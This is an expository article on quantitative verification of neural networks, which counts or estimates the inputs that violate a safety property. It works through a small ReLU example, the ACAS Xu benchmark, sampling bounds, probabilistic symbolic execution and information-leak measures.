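# Quantitative verification of neural networks: counting the inputs that violate a property

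## Verification that answers yes or no, and what a count adds

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole region of inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. It usually gives a yes-or-no answer to whether any input in the region makes the network violate a stated property. Quantitative verification counts or estimates how many inputs in the same region violate that property. The result can be an exact count, an interval certain to contain the true count, or an estimate with a stated chance of being wrong. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents an early tool of this kind and describes its estimates as the first with a proven error bound.

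### Networks and properties

A neural network is a function built from layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification starts after training, when they no longer change.

A ReLU network uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), as its activation function, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when its sum is negative. With the state of every neuron fixed, the network computes a linear function, which is easy to analyse. The full network is harder to analyse because different inputs can put the neurons in different states.

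In a binarized network, every weight is +1 or −1, and every neuron outputs one of two values depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. For example, suppose a neuron has three inputs, each +1 or −1, with weights +1, −1 and +1 and a threshold of 0. It outputs +1 exactly when at least two of these statements hold: the first input is +1, the second is −1, the third is +1. Any binarized neuron can be written as a formula in propositional logic, and so can a whole binarized network, though its formula is long. Binarized networks need little memory and run fast, so engineers use them on embedded devices.

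A property consists of a condition P on the inputs, which defines the region of interest, and a condition Q on the outputs, which by the usual convention describes the bad outcome. For example, if the output must never fall below zero, Q is "the output is below zero". An input violates the property when it satisfies P and the network's output on it satisfies Q.

One small network will serve as the running example throughout. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

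y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

P restricts both inputs to values between 0 and 1, so the region is the unit square. Q is the condition for a violation, y ≥ 1/2. At the centre, (1/2, 1/2), both neurons give 0, so y = 0, and at the corner (1, 0), y = −1. Neither point violates the property. At (1, 1), the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0, so y = 1, which violates the property.

### How a complete verifier reaches its answer

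Decision verification means determining whether a violating input exists for a given network, P and Q. Tools report SAT ("satisfiable") if one exists, usually along with the input itself as a counterexample, and UNSAT if none does. A complete verifier always gives the correct answer if it has enough time.

A complete but slow method is to check every combination of ReLU states. Each ReLU neuron has two states, so a network with n of them has at most 2ⁿ combinations. The network is linear within each combination, so a standard linear-programming routine can look for a violation there. Checking them all is infeasible with 300 neurons. Practical verifiers avoid most of the work by using linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

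Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU by straight lines that lie above and below it. In the running example, suppose the aim is to prove that y stays below 1/2. On the unit square, the first neuron's sum, z = x1 + x2 − 1, ranges from −1 to 1. Over that range the graph of ReLU lies on or below the line (z + 1)/2, so the first neuron outputs at most (x1 + x2)/2. The second neuron enters with a minus sign, so it needs a line below its graph, and the constant 0 works. Together these give y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2, which is at most 1 on the square. This bound takes only a few additions to compute and holds at every point of the square, but it does not prove y < 1/2, so a tool that used only this bound would have to return "unknown".

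Branch and bound splits the problem into parts and bounds each part again, because the lines fit more tightly over a smaller range. Suppose we split the square at x2 = 1/2. On the lower half, the first neuron's sum is at most 1/2, and the line above its ReLU drops to (z + 1)/3, which is (x1 + x2)/3. For the second neuron, we now use the lower line (x1 − x2)/3, which is valid because ReLU(z) is never less than z/3. The x1 terms cancel, leaving y ≤ (2/3)·x2 ≤ 1/3, so the lower half contains no violation and the search can drop it. The search continues on the upper half, where the corner (1, 1) gives y = 1. This violates the property, so the answer is SAT.

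The proof depends on the slope of the lower line. If we replace that line with the constant 0, the bound on the lower half is exactly 1/2, and the proof narrowly fails. Modern tools therefore tune these slopes automatically.

A verifier can also branch on a neuron instead of on the inputs, treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. Once it has fixed every neuron in a case, the network is linear there and the linear-programming answer is exact, so the process has to end. It rarely needs to split on every neuron. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an early complete verifier, extends the simplex method, an algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. In its experiments, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the states of the rest.

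*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the current state of the art. As in the year before, the best performers ran linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. The competition also shows how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, a minimal baseline, searches for a counterexample, tries bound propagation if it finds none, and never branches. It settled 92 of 186 questions about aircraft networks, while three tools that branch settled all 186. Even the best tools can still run out of time. On 60 questions about image classifiers, chosen to include some very hard ones, the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 38.

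### The violation set and its size

The violation set contains every input in the region for which the network violates the property. Decision verification checks whether this set is empty. The violation rate is the size of the violation set divided by the size of the region. Depending on the application, size can mean a number of grid points, a volume or a probability.

In the running example, the violation set is a quadrilateral in the upper right of the unit square, with corners at (1/2, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3/4) and (3/4, 3/4). The last corner lies on the diagonal x1 = x2, where the second neuron switches state. The quadrilateral has area 3/32 and the square has area 1, so the violation rate by area is 3/32, or about 9.4%.

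For a binarized network with two-valued inputs the set is finite, and its size is a whole number that logic can express. Take the formula

(a or b) and (b or c)

with three variables that can each be true or false. A model of the formula is an assignment that makes it true, and the model count is the number of models. If b is true, both brackets hold whatever a and c are, which gives four models. If b is false, a and c must both be true, which gives one more. The model count is 5, out of 8 possible assignments. The problem of computing such counts has the name #SAT (say "sharp SAT").

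Now suppose that a and b stand for the inputs of a network, while c is a helper variable needed only to write the formula. The projected count onto a and b is the number of combinations of a and b that can be completed to a model. There are three such combinations, namely both true, only a true, and only b true. The plain model count of 5 is too high because it counts each of the two inputs with b true twice, once for each value of c. Formulas that encode networks contain many helper variables for the hidden neurons, so Baluta and colleagues reduce the verification question to a projected count.

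### What yes or no leaves out

An UNSAT answer is already a count, namely zero. A SAT answer means "at least one", and that covers very different networks.

Two networks on the same unit square have one neuron each, and a violation now means y ≥ 1. The first computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which reaches 1 only at the corner (1, 1), so it fails on a single point, with area zero. The second computes ReLU(x1 + x2), which is at least 1 everywhere on or above the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so it fails on half the square. A complete verifier reports SAT for both and could correctly return the same counterexample, (1, 1), each time.

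Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, list several uses for the count of violating inputs, which yes-or-no verification does not provide. With it, engineers could rank candidate networks that all violate the property, train networks to reduce the count, and estimate how likely an unsafe action is. That estimate assumes that inputs are evenly spread over the region, which will not be true of many real systems.

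Baluta and colleagues make a statistical argument for counting. Training is a random process, and designers usually claim only that a network behaves well with high probability, so the existence of a bad input is unsurprising, but a large number of them would be informative. For some properties, the yes-or-no question hardly makes sense. One of their examples is a fairness check that changes only the gender in a person's record and tests whether the network's prediction stays the same. Nearly any network will have one record for which it does and one for which it does not, so the share of records whose prediction changes is more useful.

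Counting the inputs that violate a property is in general computationally harder than deciding whether any exist, which is already NP-complete for ReLU networks.

### The ACAS Xu benchmark

The standard test case in this field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft either to carry on or to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. The table's size raised concern about the memory of certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing the table with neural networks, which fit in less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues used an early prototype of these networks as their case study, and verification researchers have used it ever since.

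The prototype consists of 45 networks. Each has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The developers divided two more quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, into a few discrete values and trained a separate network for each combination, which is the source of names such as "network 2.7". Every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the *lowest* score.

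Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, of which φ2 matters most for counting. It requires that when the intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft, "clear of conflict" (carry on) never gets the highest score, which marks the worst option.

Most of the networks violate φ2, but the sources disagree on how many. Katz and colleagues (2017) tested 36 of the 45 networks and reported 35 violations. The competition results in Ladner and colleagues cover all 45 and show 39 violations, 34 of them among the original 36. The extra violation in the 2017 count is probably an artefact, because Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) noted in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples on two safe ACAS Xu networks. Marzari and colleagues write that φ2 fails on "34 over 45" models, but their results table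 only lists networks from the original 36. The safest figures are 34 of 36, or 39 of 45.

Checking whether a network satisfies φ2 is now quick. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found most of the violations in about a third of a second each, and its slowest proof that a network has no violations took 12.9 seconds, for network 3.3. It is less clear what a violation of φ2 means for safety. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which can produce a turn even when the intruder is far away.

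Marzari and colleagues then estimated violation rates for φ2, with intervals that hold with at least 99% confidence. The interval runs from 2.35% to 5.22% for network 2.7 and from 0.10% to 2.61% for network 4.9. These intervals give much more information than a SAT result does, since they rule out both a single violating point and violations on half the region. They are still too wide to rank the networks, which was one of the paper's stated aims. The 34 intervals are nearly 3 percentage points wide on average, and all of them contain 2.4%. One of them, from 0% to 2.54%, is for network 3.3, although a separate run of α,β-CROWN in the same paper returned UNSAT for that network, which means its true violation rate is zero.

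## What is being counted: grid points, volume or probability

Let D be the region where the condition P holds, and let V be the violation set inside D. Researchers measure the sizes of V and D, and therefore the violation rate, in three ways.

A grid count needs a finite set G of inputs in D, usually evenly spaced. The rate is the number of points of G that lie in V, divided by the number of points in G. The volume rate is vol(V)/vol(D), where volume means area for a network with two inputs and the corresponding higher-dimensional quantity for a network with more. A probability needs a distribution over D that describes how often each input occurs. If the distribution has density p, the probability of a violation is the integral of p over V:

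P(violation) = ∫_V p(x) dx

These measures give different numbers on the running example. On the 5×5 grid, where each input is 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, the violating points are (1/2, 1), (3/4, 1), (1, 1), (3/4, 3/4) and (1, 3/4), so 5 of 25 points, or 20%, violate the property. On the 101×101 grid, with steps of 0.01, 1,001 of 10,201 points do, or 9.81%. With steps of 0.001, the rate is 9.42%. The area of the violating region, as before, is 3/32, or 9.375%.

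If large inputs are more common than small ones, with density 4·x1·x2, the probability of a violation is the integral of that density over the violation set, which is 137/512, or about 26.8%. If small inputs are more common, with the mirror-image density 4(1 − x1)(1 − x2), the probability for the same network and violation set is 11/1536, or about 0.7%.

Probability includes the other two measures as special cases. A uniform distribution over D gives the volume rate, and equal weight on every grid point gives the grid rate. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) treat the counting problem of Marzari and colleagues as the uniform case of their own problem. For networks with m binary inputs, Baluta and colleagues divide the count by 2^m and read the result as a probability under uniform inputs. Any other distribution would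 need a weighted count, which they leave to future work. Counting methods cannot show whether the chosen distribution matches real use.

### What a grid loses

Marzari and colleagues define their count on a grid even for networks with continuous inputs. They assume a discrete input space "without loss of generality", arguing that a machine can represent only a limited number of decimal digits. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) repeat the argument in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*.

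The claim holds for an even, fine grid and a network with few inputs. In the running example, the grid rate exceeds the area by roughly 0.44 divided by the number of steps per side, so it approaches the area quickly as the grid gets finer. The excess arises because the violation set runs along two edges of the square, and a grid point on an edge counts as much as an interior one even though half of its cell lies outside the square. If we instead place the points at the centres of 100×100 equal cells, 950 of the 10,000 points (9.5%) violate the property.

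The grid has to be finer when the network has more inputs. *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints* (2011) quotes a theorem of J. M. Wills for convex bodies in m dimensions.

If the body contains a ball of radius r, measured in grid steps, with r greater than √m/2, then the number of grid points in the body lies between vol·(1 − √m/(2r))^m and vol·(1 + √m/(2r))^m. This follows from placing a unit cube around each grid point in the body. No point of a cube is further than √m/2 from its centre, so the cubes extend at most √m/2 beyond the body's surface and cover every point in the body that is more than √m/2 from the surface. *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints* gives the theorem only for bodies without flat faces, but the cube argument also works for polytopes, which make up the violation sets of ReLU networks.

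Suppose a network has five inputs and a violating polytope in the unit box contains a ball of radius 0.1. To guarantee a count within 10% of the volume, the theorem requires about 580 steps per input, or 6.6 × 10¹³ grid points in all. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (2026) uses the same idea in an algorithm that scales up a convex body until the number of integer points inside approximates its volume, then approximately counts those points. The method requires nonnegative coefficients in the inequalities that define the body, but neural network weights can be positive or negative.

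Marzari and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on φ2. Their intervals for the violation rate were 64.8 percentage points wide on average with one decimal place, 2.83 with three and 2.2 with five, while the running time rose from about 213 to 315 minutes. Three places therefore seem adequate for these five-input networks, although the test compared only interval width, not distance from the true rate.

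Raw counts are harder to interpret than rates. For network 2.7, the same paper reports at least 23,547 violating points at three decimal places. That is 2.35% of the 1,001² points in a grid for two inputs that each range over an interval of length 1. The network has five inputs, so the full grid and the number of violating points in it are both far larger.

The appeal to machine resolution has a further weakness, because the numbers a computer stores are not evenly spaced. The textbook page *Floating-point numbers* explains that the format has as many values between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 1/2 and 1, and that this continues at each halving. In the common 32-bit format, only about one in 127 of the values between 0 and 1 is 1/2 or larger. Every violating point in the running example has both coordinates at 1/2 or above. Counting all pairs of 32-bit numbers in the unit square therefore gives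 a violation rate of (3/8)/127², or about 0.0023%, some 4,000 times smaller than the rate by area. Marzari and colleagues use evenly spaced decimals, so this does not affect their results, but the even grid is a modelling choice and not a property of the hardware.

For some systems, the real inputs lie on a grid, which the continuous region only approximates. A pixel in a stored image typically has one of 256 values, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) analyses 35 methods for finding adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies. Almost all the methods search the continuous range, and rounding the result to a valid image can undo the misclassification. A decision verifier that works on the continuous region can also return a counterexample that no image file could contain.

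### Violations with zero volume

A set has measure zero if its volume is zero. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015) gives the example of a line segment in a plane and notes that a point drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in such a set.

One of the one-neuron networks above, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with y ≥ 1 as the violation, has such a violation set, the single corner (1, 1). Its grid rate is 4% on the 5×5 grid and about 0.01% on the 101×101 grid. The decision answer is SAT, but the probability of a violation is zero under every distribution with a density, so random sampling will not find the corner. This network is a counterexample to the claim by Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, that a violation probability of exactly zero corresponds to a formally verifiable network.

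The mismatch depends on defining a violation with ≥. If a violation instead required y > c for some threshold c, the volume would be zero only if there were no violations. A ReLU network is continuous, so if y exceeds c at one point of the square, it also exceeds c at all nearby points in the square, and those have positive area.

The choice between ≤ and < can also change the rate. The same network outputs exactly 0 on the lower-left half of the square, so the rate by area is 1/2 if a violation means y ≤ 0 and 0 if it means y < 0. Boetius and colleagues have to exclude such cases when they prove that their algorithm always finishes, because bounds that only approach the threshold may never show which side the output is on. They assume that the output lies exactly on the threshold with probability zero, and suggest moving the threshold slightly if this assumption fails.

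A grid count can also underestimate the volume of the violation set. A strip of violations narrower than the grid step can pass between the grid points, so the count is zero although the volume is positive.

### Uniform inputs in many dimensions

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28×28 pixels, so a network that reads them has 784 inputs. Suppose D is the box of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. A point of D lies more than 0.01 from every face if all its pixels are between 0.01 and 0.99. Under the uniform distribution, each pixel meets this condition with probability 0.98, so all 784 do with probability 0.98^784, about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. With five inputs, the probability would be about 90%.

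The University of Houston's *LectureNote 11* shows that, in general, shrinking a d-dimensional set by a factor of 1 − ε leaves (1 − ε)^d of its volume, so most of the volume lies near the surface when d is large. Lecture slides from UMass Amherst describe this as "All points are outliers".

Real digits also lie near a face of the box, since that takes only one nearly black or nearly white pixel and a digit has hundreds. But uniform sampling draws every pixel independently, so the average brightness of a sampled image is 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Practically all of these images are grey noise, whereas handwritten digits are mostly black. A violation rate over the whole box therefore measures how often the network violates the property on noise.

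Researchers often use a small ball around a real image instead, and Webb and colleagues offer a uniform distribution on such a ball as one option. In 784 dimensions, a ball of half the radius has 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, about 10⁻²³⁶. If a network misclassified every image within half the radius and none beyond it, its violation rate would be 10⁻²³⁶. No feasible amount of sampling could distinguish that rate from zero, yet the correct answer to the decision problem would be SAT, meaning that a violation exists. Real networks are unlikely to behave this way, but the example shows that the violation rate under a uniform distribution on a ball describes perturbations of almost the full radius.

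Shares by grid points and by volume also diverge in high dimension. Image files store each pixel as one of 256 values, and 250 of these lie between 0.01 and 0.99 after rescaling. The share of possible 784-pixel images that stay more than 0.01 from every face is (250/256)^784, or about 8.4 × 10⁻⁹, roughly one-sixteenth of the share by volume.

### Kinds of guarantee

Exact rates often take too much computation, so many tools return a weaker guarantee. The table applies five kinds of guarantee to the running example.

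| Guarantee | Possible result | What a result of zero would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 1,001 of 10,201 grid points | No grid point violates the property |
| Guaranteed interval | Between 6.25% and 12.5% of the area | If the upper end is zero, the violation set has zero volume |
| (ε, δ) count with ε = 0.8 | An estimate between 557 and 1,801 grid points, with probability at least 1 − δ | No grid point violates the property, with confidence 1 − δ |
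| One-sided bound | At least 8% of the area, with 99% confidence | If a lower bound is zero, nothing follows |
| Additive error of 0.01 | An estimate between 8.4% and 10.4% of the area, with probability at least 99% | The rate is at most 1%, with 99% confidence |

The guaranteed interval comes from two boxes. Every point with both inputs between 3/4 and 1 violates the property, and this box covers 1/16 of the square. All violations lie in the box where x1 is at least 1/2 and x2 is at least 3/4, which covers 1/8. The true violation rate is therefore between 1/16 and 1/8. A lower bound above zero proves that violations exist, and an upper bound below the tolerated rate proves that the network meets the tolerance.

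*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes such intervals for ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. Its property P2 forbids "clear of conflict" from getting the lowest score, whereas φ2 forbids it from getting the highest. For network 3.1 the violation probability lies between 2.8% and 7.7%, so violations exist. For network 1.6 it lies between 0% and 1.5%, which does not settle whether any violation exists. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic could make such bounds wrong, and Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that they do not handle these errors.

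An (ε, δ) count limits the *relative* error. Baluta and colleagues define it as an estimate that, with probability at least 1 − δ, lies between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε. If the true count is 1 or more, the estimate is therefore positive with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a counter also solves the decision problem, with a small chance of error, which is one reason the guarantee takes a lot of computation.

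One-sided bounds with a confidence level take less computation. The approximate counter of Marzari and colleagues returns a lower bound on the violation rate that is correct with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt), where t is the number of repetitions and β is a tolerance setting. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 99.2%. A second run on the safe inputs gives an upper bound with the same confidence. Marzari and colleagues also claim at least 99% confidence for the resulting interval, but either bound can be wrong, and summing the two failure probabilities gives a guarantee of only 98.4% that both are correct.

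*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses a one-sided bound from the statistician Samuel Wilks. If n random inputs from a region are all safe, then at least a fraction R of the region is safe, with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. This holds because if the safe fraction were below R, the chance of n safe draws would be less than Rⁿ. Showing with 99% confidence that at least 99.9% of a region is safe takes 4,603 draws (ln(0.01)/ln(0.999), rounded up), all of them safe.

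Additive error comes from plain random sampling. Draw n independent inputs from the chosen distribution, run the network on each, and let p̂ be the fraction that violate the property and p the true rate. Each draw contributes a value X that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, with mean p. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, states that for any λ the average of exp(λ(X − p)) is at most exp(λ²/8). For n independent draws the bounds multiply, and Markov's inequality then gives

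P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε + nλ²/8)

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is 26,492 samples. The same sample size works for a network with 5 inputs or 784, because the derivation uses only the zeros and ones. Lowering δ from 1% to 0.01% less than doubles n, to 49,518, while halving ε quadruples it.

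Random sampling compares well with the approximate counter of Marzari and colleagues. Their intervals for φ2 were nearly 3 percentage points wide on average and took about four hours each. With 26,492 samples, Hoeffding's bound gives an interval 2 points wide that holds at both ends with 99% confidence, and a network of 300 neurons can process that many inputs in seconds. With 3 million samples, the number their method drew for a single step, the interval would be about 0.2 points wide, which might have been enough to rank many of the networks.

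An additive error bound of ε is of little use when the true rate is far below ε. If one input in a million violates the property, 26,492 samples will contain no violation about 97% of the time, so the estimate will be zero.

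## Counting in program analysis and in measuring information leaks

Counting inputs is older than neural network verification. Software engineers have used it to calculate how often an ordinary program fails, and security researchers have used a related count to measure how much a program reveals about a secret. Some of the engineers later applied their method to neural networks.

### The probability of a path through a program

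Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular input values. At each branch, the tool follows both sides and records the condition an input must satisfy to take each one. A solver discards any path that no input can take. The conditions along a path, joined by "and", form its path condition. A deterministic program takes one path for each input, so the path conditions split the input domain into separate sets.

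Ordinary symbolic execution only checks whether each path condition has a solution. In *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*, Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser (2012) instead count the solutions and divide by the number of possible inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, the result is the probability that the program takes that path.

An example in Visser's slides on *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution* has two branches. Its inputs x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 99, and A to D stand for pieces of code:

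```
if (y == 10*x) A; else B;
if (x > 3 && y > 10) C; else D;
```

Ten inputs satisfy y = 10x, one for each x from 0 to 9. Six of them also satisfy the second condition, x > 3 and y > 10. In total, 96 × 89 = 8,544 inputs satisfy the second condition, so the other 8,538 come through B.

| Path | Inputs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 6 | 0.06% |
| A, then D | 4 | 0.04% |
| B, then C | 8,538 | 85.38% |
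| B, then D | 1,452 | 14.52% |

If running A and then C crashes the program, ordinary symbolic execution finds that the crash is possible, and counting shows that 0.06% of inputs cause it. A hundred random tests would miss the crash about 94% of the time.

The main example of Geldenhuys and colleagues is a program that takes three whole numbers between −1000 and 1000 and classifies the triangle with those sides as scalene, isosceles, equilateral or impossible. Of the 2,001³ inputs, 1,000 give equilateral triangles, so the program should answer "equilateral" with probability 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, and the tool returned this figure. A programmer can therefore check code by comparing its counts with counts worked out by hand or with those for another program that does the same job.

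In one such comparison, Geldenhuys and colleagues seem to have misread the result. Two correct programs classified 49.9% of inputs from 0 to 2³⁰ as scalene, while the program from their main example classified only 16.7% that way. They present the comparison as a way to catch integer overflow, which happens when a sum is too large for the computer's number format. But the sum of two numbers in this range overflows only if both are 2³⁰. The printed code has a reversed comparison (a + c ≥ b instead of a + c ≤ b), so it returns "scalene" only when b is longer than the other two sides together, which is impossible in a triangle. One-sixth of positive triples have this form, which matches the 16.7%.

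Very unlikely paths can also point to bugs. Geldenhuys and colleagues analysed all sequences of four insertions and deletions on a binary tree, a data structure for storing values in order. One of the least likely paths inserted a value and then tried to delete it three times. Its low probability was odd, because deleting from an empty tree should be common. The code never deleted the root, so the tree was never empty after the first insertion. An earlier study of the same code had missed this bug.

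### Usage profiles and unfinished paths

Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser (2013), in *Reliability Analysis in Symbolic Pathfinder*, use these counts to compute a program's reliability, the probability that it finishes without a failure. They drop the assumption that all inputs are equally likely. Instead, the user supplies a usage profile, which divides the input domain into scenarios c₁, c₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Within a scenario, inputs are equally likely. If PC₁, PC₂ and so on are the path conditions that lead to failure, and # counts the inputs that satisfy a condition, then

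P(failure) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ · #(PCᵢ and cⱼ) / #(cⱼ)

The profile can greatly change the computed reliability. For a binary tree with a faulty delete operation and sequences of five operations, reliability was 99.459% when all operations and values were equally likely. It was exactly 100% when the last two operations were never deletions, although the code had the same fault.

Loops create another difficulty because a program may run for a very long time or never stop. The tool therefore gives up on a path at a set depth and labels it "grey". If a share s of inputs succeeds and a share g is grey, the true reliability is guaranteed to lie between s and s + g. For a simplified controller of an aircraft's wing flap in weak wind, s was 65.9% and g was 1.1%, so the reliability lay between 65.9% and 67.0%. Raising the depth limit from 70 to 500 did not narrow the interval, because some inputs keep the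 loop running forever. Filieri and colleagues call 1 − g the "confidence", but it is an exact share of inputs, not a statistical confidence level.

The tool's largest test was a NASA prototype that decides whether to abort a crewed launch. The prototype has about 1,400 lines of code and 36 inputs. The tool found 3,754 paths, of which 432 (11.5%) led to an abort, but for inputs drawn uniformly at random, the probability of an abort was only 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. The number of bad paths is therefore a poor guide to the number of bad inputs. Finding the paths took 8 seconds and computing the probabilities took another 6.

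### How the counters work

When the inputs are whole numbers and every condition is linear, a path condition describes a polytope, and its solutions are the lattice points (points with whole-number coordinates) inside. Both teams counted them with LattE, a program based on an algorithm by Alexander Barvinok.

The algorithm counts the points without listing them. In one dimension, it can represent the numbers 0 to 99 as the sum 1 + z + z² + … + z⁹⁹, which equals (1 − z¹⁰⁰)/(1 − z). As z approaches 1, this fraction approaches 100, the number of points. The formula would be just as short for a million points. In higher dimensions, the algorithm builds a sum of similar fractions. The range of the inputs therefore hardly affects the running time. In one of the tests by Geldenhuys and colleagues, the analysis took 57 seconds whether the values went up to 9 or 499.

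The number of variables affects running time far more. Filieri and colleagues describe LattE's running time as polynomial in the number of variables, but Barvinok's algorithm is guaranteed to run in polynomial time only when that number is fixed.

LattE also accepts only equations and inequalities joined by "and". To count the solutions with x ≠ 0, the tool counts all solutions and subtracts those with x = 0. With n such conditions, it has to correct for overlaps between the excluded sets, which can take 2ⁿ calls to LattE. Geldenhuys and colleagues reduce the work by slicing, which means dropping the conditions that do not affect the newest branch, and by storing every count for reuse. Without slicing, the analysis took 7.3 times as long on both of their test programs. Without reuse, it took 1.47 and 1.23 times as long.

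SAT-based counters suit programs with overflow, bit operations or other non-linear steps. They translate the program into a propositional formula over bits and count its solutions projected onto the input bits. Some count exactly, and others use random hashing to estimate the count, as Baluta and colleagues' tool does for binarized networks.

### What an output reveals about a secret

Quantitative information flow measures how much an observer learns about a program's secret input from its public output. Some leakage is unavoidable. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2001) point out that a password check leaks a little even when it rejects a guess, because the attacker can rule out that password.

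Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* compares two ways to measure information leaks. Let S be the secret input of a deterministic program and O its output. Secrets that produce the same output form a class, and an observer who sees O learns only which class S is in.

Shannon leakage uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = Σ P(x) · log₂(1/P(x))

The leakage is H(S) − H(S|O), where H(S|O) is the average uncertainty about the secret that remains after the observer sees the output. For a deterministic program, the leakage equals H(O), the entropy of the output.

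Min-entropy leakage uses the probability of guessing the secret in one try. Before the program runs, the best guess is the most likely secret, and Smith calls its probability the vulnerability, V(S). Let V(S|O) be the average probability of a correct guess after seeing the output. The leakage is

log₂( V(S|O) / V(S) )

Suppose there are N equally likely secrets. The secret falls in a class of m secrets with probability m/N, and a guess within that class is right with probability 1/m. Each class therefore contributes 1/N to V(S|O). There is one class for each of the k possible outputs, so V(S|O) = k/N. Since V(S) = 1/N, the min-entropy leakage is log₂ k.

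A check of a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible secrets and two outputs, "accepted" and "rejected". The min-entropy leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The Shannon leakage is

(1/10,000) · log₂(10,000) + (9,999/10,000) · log₂(10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0015 bits

The figures differ because they measure different things. One run of the check doubles the chance of guessing the PIN in one try, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but it lowers the average number of guesses needed to find the PIN only from 5,000.5 to 4,999.5.

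A program that reveals whether the PIN is even also has two outputs, so its min-entropy leakage is 1 bit as well. But the average number of guesses falls to 2,500.5, and the Shannon leakage is 1 bit. The two programs therefore have the same min-entropy leakage but different Shannon leakage.

Smith gives two programs for which Shannon leakage is misleading. Both take a 32-bit secret. The first outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and outputs 1 otherwise. The second always outputs the secret's last five bits.

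| Program | Shannon leakage (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Chance of guessing the secret in one try afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN check | 0.0015 | 1 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Is the PIN even? | 1 | 1 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Whole 32-bit secret if divisible by 8 | 4.17 | 29 | 1 in 8 |
| Last five bits of a 32-bit secret | 5 | 5 | 1 in 134 million |

The program that reveals the entire secret one time in eight is safer by Shannon leakage than the one that always withholds 27 bits. Min-entropy is therefore needed to support a claim that an attacker is unlikely to guess the secret on the first try. Shannon entropy can support a claim about the average number of guesses. Smith quotes a bound that an attacker needs more than 2^(h−2) guesses on average if h bits of Shannon entropy remain, with h at least 2. But the average can be high even when the attacker has a good chance of guessing the secret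 on the first try.

Measuring a violation rate requires counting the inputs that lead to a bad output, whereas measuring min-entropy leakage with equally likely secrets requires counting the distinct outputs. If a formula describes the whole program, the first is a projected count onto the input variables and the second a projected count onto the output variables. Neither count determines the other. The PIN check and the test for an even PIN both have two outputs, but the first accepts one input and the second returns "yes" for 5,000. Shannon leakage depends on how many inputs lead to each output, so computing it takes a separate count for each output.

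### A ReLU network as a program

Each ReLU neuron amounts to an if-statement on the sign of its weighted sum, so a ReLU network is a loop-free program with one branch per neuron. An activation pattern, which records which neurons are active, corresponds to a path through this program, and its path condition consists of linear inequalities on the inputs. *NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) translates a trained network into Java so that Symbolic PathFinder, which Geldenhuys and colleagues and Filieri and colleagues extended, can analyse it.

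The running example has two neurons and so four paths, each covering a quarter of the unit square. On the 101×101 grid, the path with only the first neuron active contains 676 violating points, and the path with both neurons active contains 325. The other two contain none, because the output cannot be positive when the first neuron is inactive. The total is 1,001 points, the same as the earlier count.

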